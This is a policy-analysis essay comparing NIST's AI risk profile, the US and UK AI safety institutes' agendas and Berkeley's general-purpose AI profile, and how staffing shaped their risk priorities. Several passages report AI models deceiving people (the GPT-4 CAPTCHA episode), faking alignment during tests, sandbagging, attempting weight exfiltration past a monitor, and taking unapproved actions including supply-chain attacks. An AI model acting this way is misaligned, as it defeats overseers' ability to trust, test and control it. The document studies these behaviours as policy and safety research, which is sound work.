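Christiano had also written for years about how AI systems might escape human control, so the guidance can't have omitted that subject because nobody senior in the office cared about it. How much of the draft he wrote is unclear, since the institute named no individual authors and he had been in the post for only about three months.

Other staff had similar backgrounds. Kelly told CSIS that the institute had teams of experts from "a lot of the leading safety labs", and that it was recruiting researchers from MIT and Stanford to work with NIST's scientists. So it is reasonable to treat the institute as having strong safety expertise, though its managers came mostly from government.

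### The reported opposition to Christiano

VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* (March 2024) reported the threats to resign over Christiano, citing "at least two sources with direct knowledge". The sources said employees objected to his links with effective altruism and longtermism, a view that gives great weight to the distant future, and feared for the institute's objectivity. One source said officials had rushed the hiring through in secret. The appointment reportedly came directly from Raimondo.

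VentureBeat did not name anyone who had threatened to resign, say how many had, or say whether its sources worked at NIST. Raimondo, Kelly and Christiano had not replied to its requests for comment when it published the article. When Raimondo announced the appointments in April, she defended all the new leaders as "the best in their fields", according to an Ars Technica article excerpted in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*. Ars Technica called the VentureBeat report controversial. Slashdot's headline misstates the appointment, because Kelly ran the institute.

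Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation outside NIST, was the only person VentureBeat interviewed by name. He sympathised with scientists who were used to "highly grounded" measurement and now had to help evaluate "hypothetical risks". But he said that Biden's order had asked for work on CBRN, for which Christiano was "extremely qualified". By Kaushik's account, the government already wanted the work done and hired someone who could do it.

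If many career staff objected, that would strengthen the case for the profile as a baseline, because it would mean they saw the safety community's approach as foreign to NIST. The sourcing is too thin to support much of this. The reports of objections do suggest that the institute had reasons to be cautious in its first guidance, as does an earlier dispute with Congress. In December 2023, members of both parties on the House Science Committee criticised NIST for a lack of transparency about the institute's research grants. VentureBeat's *Biden appoints AI Safety Institute leaders as NIST funding concerns linger* reports that they were particularly concerned about a planned partnership with RAND, which has ties to effective altruism. An institute under such scrutiny might well have preferred to start with weapons and cybercrime, though there is no direct evidence that it reasoned this way.

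### What the order asked each office to do

The main alternative explanation for the differences between the two documents is that President Biden asked for different things in each. He commissioned both in the same section of Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), with the same 270-day deadline.

| | The profile | The misuse guidance |
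|---|---|---|
| Clause | 4.1(a)(i)(A) | 4.1(a)(ii)(A) |
| Wording | "a companion resource to the AI Risk Management Framework", for generative AI | guidelines on "assessing and managing the safety, security, and trustworthiness of dual-use foundation models" |
| What it settled | Broad scope and audience | The kind of model, and so the focus on security |
| What it left open | Which risks to list | Whether to cover only misuse |

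Biden's instructions for the profile made it hard for NIST to leave out privacy or bias, since both are in the framework, but did not require anything on copyright or environmental damage. The order also sets out eight guiding principles, which the profile follows only loosely. NIST left jobs off its list, though one principle is about supporting workers, and included environmental damage, which none of the principles mentions. NIST therefore had real discretion, and its list is some evidence of its judgement.

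The order's wording explains why weapons and cyberattack are so prominent in the guidance. Both are in the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, and Biden separately asked NIST for ways to evaluate harmful capabilities "in the areas of cybersecurity and biosecurity". Career staff with the same assignment would very probably have written about these two dangers too. The sexual imagery is not in the definition, but the order mentions it in a passage on synthetic content.

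The guidance's restriction to misuse is harder to attribute to the President. The clause that commissioned it refers to safety, security and trustworthiness and doesn't mention misuse, although Stanford HAI described the order as focused on misuse. Biden also required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. Until NIST had written its testing guidance, those reports had to include the results of any tests for "self-replication or propagation", meaning whether a model could copy itself or spread. The institute had a mandate to write about loss of control, but it or its superiors chose to start with misuse.

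Kelly, the institute's director, described herself to CSIS as "one of the driving forces behind the AI executive order", so she had helped to write the institute's instructions. She was not from the safety community, but her role in the order makes it harder to separate what the staff wanted from what the President ordered.

### The division of labour

The institute could leave many subjects to others. When Kelly explained its focus on frontier models, she said that existing regulators had authority over AI in lending and hiring decisions. The profile dealt with bias and hallucination, and the institute's consortium had a task force on getting organisations to adopt the framework and the profile. The absence of six risks in the table is therefore only weak evidence that the institute's staff thought them unimportant.

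The profile may likewise give less detail on weapons because another office was writing about dual-use models. If so, a count of the profile's actions would understate how much NIST's career staff worried about CBRN uplift.

Neither office covered loss of control, so the division of labour between them doesn't explain the gap. The institute advised developers to turn to the profile for risks outside its guidance, but the profile has no entry on AI that escapes control. Each office may have assumed that the other, or a later document, would cover the subject.

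### The strategic vision and the plans to January 2025

The institute's strategic vision is a weaker sign of its priorities. Raimondo released it on 21 May 2024, at the start of an international AI summit in Seoul. NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* gives its two principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. Its three goals are to advance the science of AI safety, to spread good practice, and to support the institutions and communities that work on it. The release names no particular harm. Any NIST office could have listed the problems it mentions, such as the lack of standard metrics for frontier AI and immature testing methods, and they are close to the profile's remarks on how poorly people can measure AI risk.

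Kelly was more specific when she spoke to CSIS five days after the misuse draft came out. Her examples of misuse were fake depictions of events, cyberattacks, and chemical and biological weapons. For the following year she planned to test models before their release, finish the misuse guidance, publish advice on synthetic content, and bring together safety institutes from several countries in San Francisco that November. Her examples did not include loss of control, although she said that even developers could not always explain what their models did.

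That autumn, the White House put risks closer to loss of control on the institute's agenda. In a national security memorandum of 24 October 2024, Biden told the institute to write guidance on testing and managing the risks of dual-use models. The institute cites the memorandum as a basis for its second draft. Biden also told it to test whether models could carry out malicious behaviour on their own, or automate the development of other dangerous models. By the end of the year, the institute and its British counterpart had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI on biology, cyberattack, and software and AI development. Safety researchers had been asking for tests like these for years, but here too it is unclear whether the institute's staff had asked the White House for them.

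## Berkeley's profile for general-purpose AI, built on the same framework

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote their own profile of NIST's framework. They kept its four functions and numbered subcategories, so a reader can compare their advice with NIST's point by point. The US institute's guidance differed from NIST's profile in both structure and assignment, which made it hard to isolate the effect of its staff. The Berkeley profile avoids the difference in structure.

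*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) is Version 1.1 of the Berkeley profile, which first came out in 2023. It is meant mainly for companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, which other companies then adapt to many different tasks.

### The authors and their funding

Version 1.1 has eight authors, most of them from the AI Security Initiative at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. Anthony Barrett works on AI standards and on "risks of events with very high or catastrophic consequences", according to Tech Policy Press' *Anthony M. Barrett*. Jessica Newman directed the initiative when NIST released the framework, and that day published *Five Takeaways from the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), which explained how organisations could use it. Brandie Nonnecke directed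 a technology policy group at the university, according to CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics*. Nada Madkour has a doctorate in cybersecurity, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nada Madkour*.

Dan Hendrycks, who later led the Center for AI Safety, has the clearest ties to the safety community. Version 1.1 lists him only under a Berkeley laboratory, and some of the listed affiliations date from earlier work, so he may have contributed mainly to the first version.

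The funding connects the group to the safety community more clearly than most of the biographies do. In July 2021 Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, recommended $300,000 for work on AI safety standards to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit that supports university research on extreme risks. Good Ventures' *Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity* records a paired gift of $25,000 to the center. The same two organisations received $210,000 and $20,000 in April 2022. In February 2024 they received $713,000 and $200,000 for work on risk management frameworks, according to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* and Open Philanthropy's *Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity*. The six grants total about $1.47 million. None of the grant descriptions mentions the Berkeley profile, but they cover the kind of work that produced it.

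### How the group wrote it

Barrett, Newman and colleagues wrote the Berkeley profile on their own initiative, having suggested one in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) as a later addition to NIST's framework. They took comments on drafts from AI developers, other companies, civil society groups, academics and people in government. They also drew on practices that OpenAI, DeepMind and Hugging Face had already adopted, and tried out the guidance on existing models.

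In Tech Policy Press' *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*, members of the team argued that policymakers should make such standards, including criteria for unacceptable risk, mandatory for developers. NIST, which has no regulatory powers, could not easily have taken that position.

### The nine high-priority steps

Barrett and colleagues mark nine steps as the minimum they expect of anyone who uses their guidance. The codes refer to the framework's subcategories.

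1. Use the results of the other steps to decide whether to go ahead at each major stage of development or release (Manage 1.1).
2. Take responsibility for the risks that the organisation is best placed to assess (Govern 2.1).
3. Set limits beyond which a risk is unacceptable (Map 1.5).
4. Identify foreseeable uses, misuses and effects, including effects on people's rights (Map 1.1).
5. Identify whether the model could lead to severe or catastrophic harm (Map 5.1).
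6. Have red teams look for dangerous abilities and weaknesses (Measure 1.1).
7. Track important risks even if nobody can measure them yet (Measure 1.1 and 3.2).
8. Reduce risks throughout the model's life, for example through independent audits and gradual increases in scale (Manage 1.3, 2.3 and 2.4).
9. Report what could go wrong to customers, regulators and affected communities (Govern 4.2).

NIST's final profile has no equivalent list, because NIST dropped the "foundational" mark it had used in the draft.

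The seventh step is furthest from NIST's approach. Barrett and colleagues tell developers not to ignore a risk because it is hard to measure, especially if the harm could be catastrophic. They also suggest asking whether an assessment would change over more than a year. NIST has an action on documenting risks that nobody can measure, but it applies to a list from which NIST's evidence rule had already removed speculative risks.

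### Thresholds for stopping

NIST softened the framework's advice to stop work where catastrophic risks are present, while Barrett and colleagues quote that advice repeatedly, with emphasis added to the instruction to stop. This is some of the best evidence in the comparison that the authors' priorities mattered, because both groups worked from the same sentence.

Barrett and colleagues also give an example of an unacceptable risk. They say a company should not develop or deploy an AI agent that is capable of causing physical or psychological harm if there is a substantial chance that it will not follow human intentions and nobody can adequately prevent or detect this. Advanced manipulation and deception count as harmful capabilities. A powerful agent that reliably does what people intend would pass this test, as would an unreliable agent too weak to hurt anyone.

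For the most capable models, the Berkeley profile recommends a margin of safety between the worst plausible failure and the company's limit, as engineers in other fields use. Companies that plan to let anyone download a model should first offer it through controlled access and watch for problems, because they cannot shut down copies people have already downloaded.

These thresholds are still loose. The Berkeley profile does not define a "substantial" chance or put a number on any limit, and each company sets its own limits. A company with a high tolerance for risk could follow the guidance and still release a model that the Berkeley researchers would consider dangerous.

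### The two profiles risk by risk

NIST has a single list of twelve risks. Barrett and colleagues instead group their topics into effects on people and society, factors that could lead to severe or catastrophic harm, and the framework's characteristics of trustworthy AI. They acknowledge that the groups overlap. The table shows where each of NIST's risks appears in their work, followed by five subjects that have no entry in NIST's list.

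| Risk | In NIST's list | In the Berkeley profile |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN Information or Capabilities | Yes | Catastrophic factor; developers should test for it before release |
| Confabulation | Yes | Advice to describe which uses exceed a model's knowledge |
| Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content | Yes | Foreseeable misuse, with tests for toxic output |
| Data Privacy | Yes | Own subcategory, with advice on consent and opting out |
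| Environmental Impacts | Yes | Effect on society; short advice to estimate the impact of training |
| Harmful Bias or Homogenization | Yes | Own subcategory; also a catastrophic factor when one bias affects very many people |
| Human-AI Configuration | Yes | Scattered remarks on overconfidence and emotional attachment |
| Information Integrity | Yes | Disinformation as a misuse; damage to public trust or democracy as a catastrophic factor |
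| Information Security | Yes | Long guidance, especially on protecting model weights from theft |
| Intellectual Property | Yes | Brief mentions, mostly of copyright law and supplier contracts |
| Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content | Yes | Mainly a NIST action that the authors reprint |
| Value Chain and Component Integration | Yes | High-priority step on dividing duties between developers and their customers |
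| Manipulation and deception by models | No | Catastrophic factor |
| Loss of control | No | Catastrophic factor |
| Systems with the wrong objectives | No; NIST deleted it from the draft | Catastrophic factor |
| The same failure in several critical sectors | No | Catastrophic factor |
| Job losses and inequality | No; footnote only | Catastrophic factor |

All twelve of NIST's risks appear in the Berkeley profile. It gives much less room to intellectual property than NIST's profile does, although it suggests consulting artists and writers whose work developers have collected for training. It also gives less room to abusive and offensive content. Neither profile gives much room to environmental damage.

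The two groups sometimes put the same sort of harm under different headings. NIST started from what the system produced, and put its example of people in distress who react badly to a chatbot under violent and hateful content. Barrett and colleagues started from what the system could do to a person. They cite a suicide that reportedly resulted in part from conversations with a chatbot, and file it under a model's ability to manipulate people.

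The Berkeley profile uses "loss of control" to mean losing understanding and control of a system in the real world. One example is a model that escapes an isolated test environment and copies itself to another computer. The profile also covers systems that could improve their own code, and models that can detect whether they are being tested. Version 1.1 added more on sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability during a test for dangerous capabilities.

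Some of the evidence for these entries was also available to NIST. The GPT-4 system card, which is on NIST's reference list, describes how a pre-release version of the model got a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA after telling the worker it had a vision impairment. Its testers had given it goals such as gaining power and becoming hard to shut down, but had not told it to lie. Barrett and colleagues treat this as evidence of deception. They also cite the report by Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research, which NIST lists too, and a January 2024 Anthropic experiment in which standard safety training failed to remove deceptive behaviour that researchers had planted in a model.

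The Berkeley profile covers everyday harms as well as catastrophic ones. It argues that protecting people's rights and preventing disasters are connected, since disasters often fall hardest on disadvantaged people, and it provides questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The US institute's misuse guidance left out bias and privacy. Since a group with safety-community funding kept both when it worked from NIST's framework, the institute's narrow list probably reflects its assignment more than the people it recruited.

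### A worked example: Map 5.1

Under Map 5.1, organisations should identify the likelihood and magnitude of each effect a system may have, using sources such as past incidents and outside feedback. NIST and Berkeley both give advice on it.

| | NIST | Barrett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What to look for | Deepfakes, disinformation and tampered content; unforeseen failures, through hostile role-play | Weapons help, deception, wrong objectives, the same failure across sectors, job losses, awareness of being tested |
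| How to judge it | Rank the harms from content by likelihood and effect | Rate effects on a scale that goes up to catastrophic; consider estimating deaths or lost years of healthy life |
| What to do next | Consider telling users that they are dealing with AI | Compare the result with the limits set under Map 1.5 |

Suppose a company has built an agent that pays invoices and negotiates with suppliers. Staff following NIST's advice would ask whether criminals could use the agent to produce fake invoices, whether suppliers should know they are negotiating with a machine, and what happens when a colleague attacks it. Staff following the Berkeley advice would also ask whether the agent might cut costs in ways the company never wanted, whether it might mislead a supplier to get a better price, and whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test, and bad enough answers would give the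 company a reason to stop.

NIST probably emphasises content here because its working group focused on provenance. Barrett and colleagues reprint three of NIST's actions under Map 5.1 as particularly valuable, so they evidently saw the two sets of advice as compatible.

### How much the authors explain

The Berkeley team chose its own subject, and people who choose to write about catastrophic risk will naturally include it. The profile shows what safety-minded people do with NIST's framework when they are free to decide what to cover. It is weaker evidence of what NIST's own staff would have written with help from a few safety researchers and a deadline from the President.

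The two profiles also had different audiences. Frontier developers can test whether a model deceives its evaluators, while most hospitals cannot, so it made sense for the Berkeley profile to give detailed advice on this. But NIST also wrote for developers, and could have added deception or loss of control to its action on test plans for highly capable models.

The two profiles look more alike than they otherwise would because Barrett and colleagues reprinted many of NIST's actions in Version 1.1, including all seven on risk tolerance in shortened form. They italicised the borrowed text to distinguish it from their own. Some of the overlap on abusive imagery, supplier contracts and provenance therefore comes directly from NIST. The differences are harder to attribute to borrowing, since in the same revision they expanded their discussion of deception, sandbagging and job losses, none of which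 are on NIST's list.

Version 1.1 also came out six months after NIST's profile and could cite newer evidence, such as Apollo Research's finding that an OpenAI model released in September 2024 could pretend to share its developers' aims during testing. Timing cannot explain the whole difference between the profiles, because much of the evidence on deception was older.

The type of institution may matter as much as the authors. Berkeley researchers can publish a warning about loss of control without a government department's agreement. The US institute could not or did not do the same in 2024, even though Paul Christiano, who was on its staff, had stronger ties to the safety community than most of the Berkeley authors.

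In February 2026 the Berkeley group published a separate profile for AI agents, which can make decisions and pursue goals of their own, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026). Its six authors did not include Barrett and Hendrycks, the two earlier authors with the strongest record of interest in catastrophic risk. The concern with control therefore seems to have belonged to the group's wider programme, which Open Philanthropy had funded since 2021, as well as to those two people.

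## The UK AI Safety Institute's risk agenda

The UK AI Safety Institute (the UK institute) is part of a government department, but it has studied loss of control since it opened in November 2023. It also recruited more heavily from AI companies and safety organisations than any other office compared here. If such recruits decide a government's priorities, the institute's agenda should show it.

### From a taskforce to an institute

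Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and his Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, with an initial £100 million. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair in June. He found that the technology department, with about 1,500 civil servants, employed one researcher with frontier AI experience, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a doctorate to join in April.

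The government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the UK institute in November. The taskforce had also been responsible for finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening the British AI industry. According to *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a policy paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, those two jobs stayed with the department, while the institute took over the safety research.

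Ministers had paid for the work before Hogarth hired the researchers. But Hogarth credited Rajkumar with influencing many of the government's efforts on AI safety, so at least one technical recruit was advising ministers from the start.

### The recruits of the first year

Hogarth published regular progress reports, and much of their content is about hiring. The table lists the main appointments.

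| Recruit | Announced | Previous work | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yarin Gal | September 2023 | Machine learning at the University of Oxford | Research director |
| David Krueger | September 2023 | Deep learning and AI alignment at the University of Cambridge | Helped to plan the research; left by February 2024 |
| Ollie Ilott | September 2023 | Head of the Prime Minister's domestic private office | Director |
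| Jade Leung | October 2023 | AI governance at OpenAI | Safety protocols; chief technology officer from May 2024 |
| Rumman Chowdhury | October 2023 | Humane Intelligence; earlier led Twitter's machine learning ethics team | Societal impacts; left by February 2024 |
| Geoffrey Irving | February 2024 | Alignment research at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Research director |
| Chris Summerfield | February 2024 | Cognitive neuroscience at Oxford | Research director for societal impacts |

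In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said its team included people from DeepMind, Microsoft and three safety organisations: Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety, and the Center for Human Compatible AI. Its partners included ARC Evals, which later became METR. In October the Taskforce announced a partnership with Apollo Research on the possible loss of human control over AI (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023).

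Advice also came from outside the safety community. Three of the advisory board's first seven members worked in national security, including Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The British government would very probably have asked for tests on weapons and cyberattacks whoever ran the institute.

Paul Christiano also sat on that board, about seven months before he became head of AI safety at the US institute. The British office put loss of control on its first agenda, but the American office left it out of its first guidance. Advisers and employees have different kinds of influence, but this suggests that Christiano's involvement was not enough to determine whether an office included the risk.

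Chowdhury co-wrote work with Schwartz and Hall, so for about three months the UK institute had a research director from the community that shaped NIST's work on bias. In *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) wrote that she and the institute would find other ways to work together, partly so that she could concentrate on other projects.

### The agenda of November 2023

DSIT's paper set out four areas that the institute's early tests would probably cover:

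- **Dual-use capabilities** covered help with cybercrime, biology, chemistry, persuasion, disinformation and getting hold of weapons.
- **Societal impacts** covered psychological effects, privacy, manipulation, biased output, discrimination and trust in democratic institutions.
- **System safety and security** covered how easily people could break a model's safeguards or steal its weights.
- **Loss of control** covered a system's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people tried to intervene, and possibly its use in building more powerful AI.

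The UK AI Safety Institute was full of safety researchers, and from the beginning its agenda covered societal impacts, including bias and privacy, as well as weapons and autonomy. DSIT defined AI safety broadly enough to include psychological, social and economic harm, and suggested that the institute might develop ways to check training data for bias.

The paper also helps to explain why a British government document could include loss of control eight months before NIST left it out of the profile. Donelan conceded in the foreword that the existence of some risks was "contentious and polarising", but she quoted the mathematician I. J. Good: "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI, which would be hard to do if it studied only risks for which evidence already existed.

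Donelan and NIST both wanted a more empirical debate. NIST treated limited evidence as a reason to wait because it was advising organisations that mostly could not run experiments on frontier models, whereas the UK institute was going to test the models itself and so had a reason to start. That difference would have existed even if the same people had staffed both offices, although ministers or their advisers had to decide that Britain should have a body that would run its own tests.

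### How societal impacts narrowed in 2024

By February 2024 the institute was describing its work under its better-known headings of misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards. Under misuse, Hogarth prioritised chemical and biological capabilities and cyberattacks. Societal impacts now meant how interacting with AI affected people and what tasks they used it for. Hogarth did not mention bias, discrimination or privacy in that description.

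That month the AI Safety Institute also described its methods, which included uplift studies like those NIST later cited in the profile's entry on weapons.

The institute's first test results, released in May 2024, covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, autonomous systems and safeguards, but not societal impacts. In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), Hogarth acknowledged that many risks depend on how people deploy a model and announced a programme on society's resilience to them.

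Bias had thus begun to fade from the institute's agenda before any minister ruled it out. One possible reason is Chowdhury's departure, in which case staffing did affect the agenda. Another is that these harms are harder to test in a laboratory, since DSIT had expected some of the work to need data on how people used models after release. A third is that a new office with about 30 researchers could not study every risk at once. I think the second and third reasons would have been enough, but no public evidence rules out the first.

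### The renaming of February 2025

Peter Kyle became Technology Secretary after Labour won the general election of July 2024. On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, he renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

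Kyle also insisted that the institute's work "won't change". In a written statement to Parliament, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), he said the new name reflected priorities that the team had "always focused on". His claim is wrong about the 2023 plans, which named biased output and systemic discrimination, but closer to the truth about the work itself, because no post on the institute's website before the renaming had a title about bias.

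A minister made this change. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology, Kyle (2025) wrote that he had "instructed" the institute to take a leading role in testing models from anywhere, and that he had launched a new team on criminal misuse. Irving, Summerfield and Leung held senior posts before and after the change. A comparison would therefore get the main step wrong if it claimed that bias was dropped because safety researchers pushed out other concerns.

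Kyle's stated reason was that other programmes in the department dealt with bias. One was the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds work on discrimination in AI. Politics probably played a part too. Fortune (2025) set Kyle's language beside calls from the Trump administration for governments to be less risk-averse about AI. According to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, the critics included Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation whose work the AI Safety Institute had promised in 2023 to build on.

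Kyle kept loss of control on the institute's agenda. He told Onwurah that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and cited the 2025 edition of the international report on AI safety that the institute helps to produce. In narrowing the institute to security, he dropped the subject that NIST's authors knew best and kept the one that the safety community cared about most. Kyle may have been concerned about loss of control himself by then, or his technical staff may have persuaded him, but in either case the concern had survived a change of government.

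### The research agenda of May 2025

Three months later the institute published its research programme. In AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, it said it chose subjects that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that advanced AI made much worse, and that a government body was well placed to study. It listed six areas:

1. Cyber misuse
2. Dual-use science, meaning chiefly chemistry and biology
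3. Criminal misuse
4. Autonomous systems
5. Societal resilience
6. Human influence

Ministers had asked for the criminal misuse team. Its researchers wrote questions asking for help with crimes, such as how to embezzle from a company without the auditors noticing, and had a language model grade the answers as substantial help, insubstantial help or refusal. They acknowledged that this measured only whether a model complied in a single exchange.

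The section on autonomous systems is much closer to the safety community's own research. The team had broken the ability to spread across the internet into smaller abilities and written 50 test tasks for them. In one, an AI system tries to smuggle out a model's weights while doing a legitimate job, and another language model watches for signs of theft. The team also planned to study sandbagging, including whether a model might behave well until it saw evidence that testing was over.

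The institute's work on society had changed more than it had shrunk. Its research on societal resilience, which it described as new for 2025, would cover excessive reliance on AI, unreliable output that endangers health or security, and disruption to the labour market. NIST had mentioned jobs only in a footnote. The institute's research on human influence would cover manipulation and people's emotional bonds with chatbots.

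In one of the human influence studies, a player acting as a detective chats with another player and tries to work out their gender. The other player is told either to be honest or to deceive, and a chatbot can play either role. The institute wanted to learn how well AI can manipulate people, which it considered a critical step in the events that could lead to loss of control. The experiment could interest both psychologists worried about lonely users and alignment researchers worried about deception.

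### Priorities in 2026

By mid-2026 the AI Security Institute listed seven examples of its research areas: cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment, control, autonomy, human influence and societal resilience. Three of these deal with some part of loss of control. Alignment concerns whether systems behave as people intend, control how to supervise systems that may not, and autonomy what a system could do without supervision.

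The institute's publications show a similar emphasis. Judging by their titles and summaries, about ten of the roughly forty posts from February to October 2026 in the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* are on cyberattacks. A similar number are on models that act against their operators' wishes, or on how to supervise them. Two are labelled "human influence", and one reports a pilot study of productivity at work. None is about bias, copyright or energy use.

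The institute's posts are an unreliable measure of its effort on weapons, because it withholds much of its work on chemistry and biology. It did publish two studies in October on specialised biological AI, a topic that NIST had flagged in the profile and the US institute had left out of its misuse guidance. In one study, researchers removed sensitive data before training protein models. This safeguard worked well, but further training could sometimes undo it.

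The evidence on loss of control had changed by 2026. During a routine cyber test that year, the institute found that AI agents had taken sustained, unapproved action against real people and organisations. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unapproved supply-chain attack, in which an attacker reaches victims through software they depend on. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra pursued such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. An official who had no contact with safety researchers could now list loss of control as a risk by following NIST's evidence rule. The 2026 agenda is therefore a poorer test of how staffing affects priorities than the 2023 agenda.

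Ministers continued to set some of the institute's work. On 22 September Prime Minister Andy Burnham committed Britain to work towards standards for the secure development of the most capable AI. Three weeks later, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security Institute set out the practices it thought most urgent and warned that risks were now emerging during AI development, before a company releases anything.

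The institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), also advised the government, briefing the prime minister on 29 November in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. Burnham read passages from it to a parliamentary committee, which Byrne (2026) transcribes in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. In those passages, the directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models. They thought, though with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also reports their view that current safety methods have "significant limitations".

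Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter. He then called for an international agreement under which people always keep control of AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He told the committee that his intervention had come partly from the institute and partly from conversations with AI companies and other leaders.

A minister's decision is therefore harder to separate from a recruit's influence than it seemed in 2025. Leung was the Prime Minister's adviser on AI as well as the institute's chief technology officer until she gave up both full-time posts at the end of September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She had previously worked at OpenAI, and as adviser she counselled the person who set the institute's direction.

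### The twelve risks on three agendas

The table shows where the profile's twelve risks appear in the institute's plans, followed by two subjects that NIST left off its list. The last column combines the mid-2026 research areas with that year's posts.

| Risk | November 2023 | May 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN Information or Capabilities | Yes, mainly chemistry and biology | Yes, with details withheld | Yes, including biological AI tools |
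| Confabulation | No | Partly, as unreliable output | No |
| Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content | Partly, as psychological harm | Partly, as help with crime | Partly, as help with fraud and cybercrime |
| Data Privacy | Yes | Partly, as manipulation to extract personal information | No |
| Environmental Impacts | No | No | No |
| Harmful Bias or Homogenization | Yes | No, after Kyle's decision | No |
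| Human-AI Configuration | Partly, as psychological harm | Yes, as excessive reliance and emotional bonds | Partly, as flattery and influence |
| Information Integrity | Yes, as disinformation | Partly, as persuasion and mass AI-made content | Partly, as influence on people's views |
| Information Security | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intellectual Property | No | No | No |
| Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content | No | Yes, as an emerging area | Not listed, though the institute described its work in December 2025 |
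| Value Chain and Component Integration | No | Partly, as poisoned data and models | No |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Effects on jobs | No | Partly | Partly, as productivity |

Information security, CBRN and loss of control are the only subjects that the institute covered fully each time. Safety researchers and intelligence officials would both want the first two covered, so loss of control is again the better sign of the safety community's influence. It stayed on the agenda under three prime ministers, while several of the same people ran the research. Staffing is therefore a better explanation for why loss of control stayed on the agenda than for why bias disappeared from it.

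The table probably makes the institute's 2026 agenda look narrower than it was. The institute wrote a long plan in 2025 but only a short list of areas in 2026, and research on a topic can continue even when a summary omits it.

### Limits of the comparison

The UK institute tests models, while the profile advises organisations. Tests can show whether a model helps with a cyberattack or deceives its operator, but they cannot easily show whether a developer had the right to train on a novel or how much water a data centre used. Intellectual property and environmental damage would therefore probably be missing from any testing body's agenda, whoever worked there. Researchers can test for bias, however, and the institute had planned to.

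Britain also had other public bodies for many of these subjects, such as its data protection regulator for privacy, and DSIT had told the institute to avoid duplicating existing work. NIST's drafters were writing one guide for every kind of organisation, so they could not leave a risk to others as easily.

The institute also relies on the goodwill of the companies it studies, because it has no legal power to demand access to their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). AI developers usually welcome help finding weapons risks, but a copyright investigation might produce evidence for someone suing them. This reliance would favour the same risks as the recruits' interests, although there is no sign that it shaped the agenda.

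The institute also has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised it another £120 million in October 2026. An office with that budget can build 50 tests of whether a model could copy itself. The profile's eight contributors could not have produced that kind of evidence about loss of control even if they had wanted to.

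## NIST and its renamed institute under the orders of 2025 and 2026

President Trump's return to office in January 2025 allows a rough test of whether staff shaped what NIST and the US institute worked on, because the orders changed sharply and some of the staff left. If NIST's staff were the reason the profile was so broad, the agency's work should have stayed broad under the new orders. The institute's focus on a few severe dangers should have faded as its recruits from the safety community left, if they were the reason for it.

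### What the White House told NIST to remove

The White House published America's AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. In a March 2026 briefing to an outside advisory committee, NIST counted more than 90 recommended actions in the plan, over 25 of which named the agency. One instruction was to revise the framework to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change".

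Those subjects correspond to three of the profile's twelve risks. The table repeats the number of suggested actions that NIST labelled with each.

| Subject the White House named | Risk in the profile | Actions with this label | Actions with only this label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Information Integrity | 73 | 24 |
| Diversity, equity and inclusion | Harmful Bias or Homogenization | 57 | 13 |
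| Climate change | Environmental Impacts | 4 | 3 |

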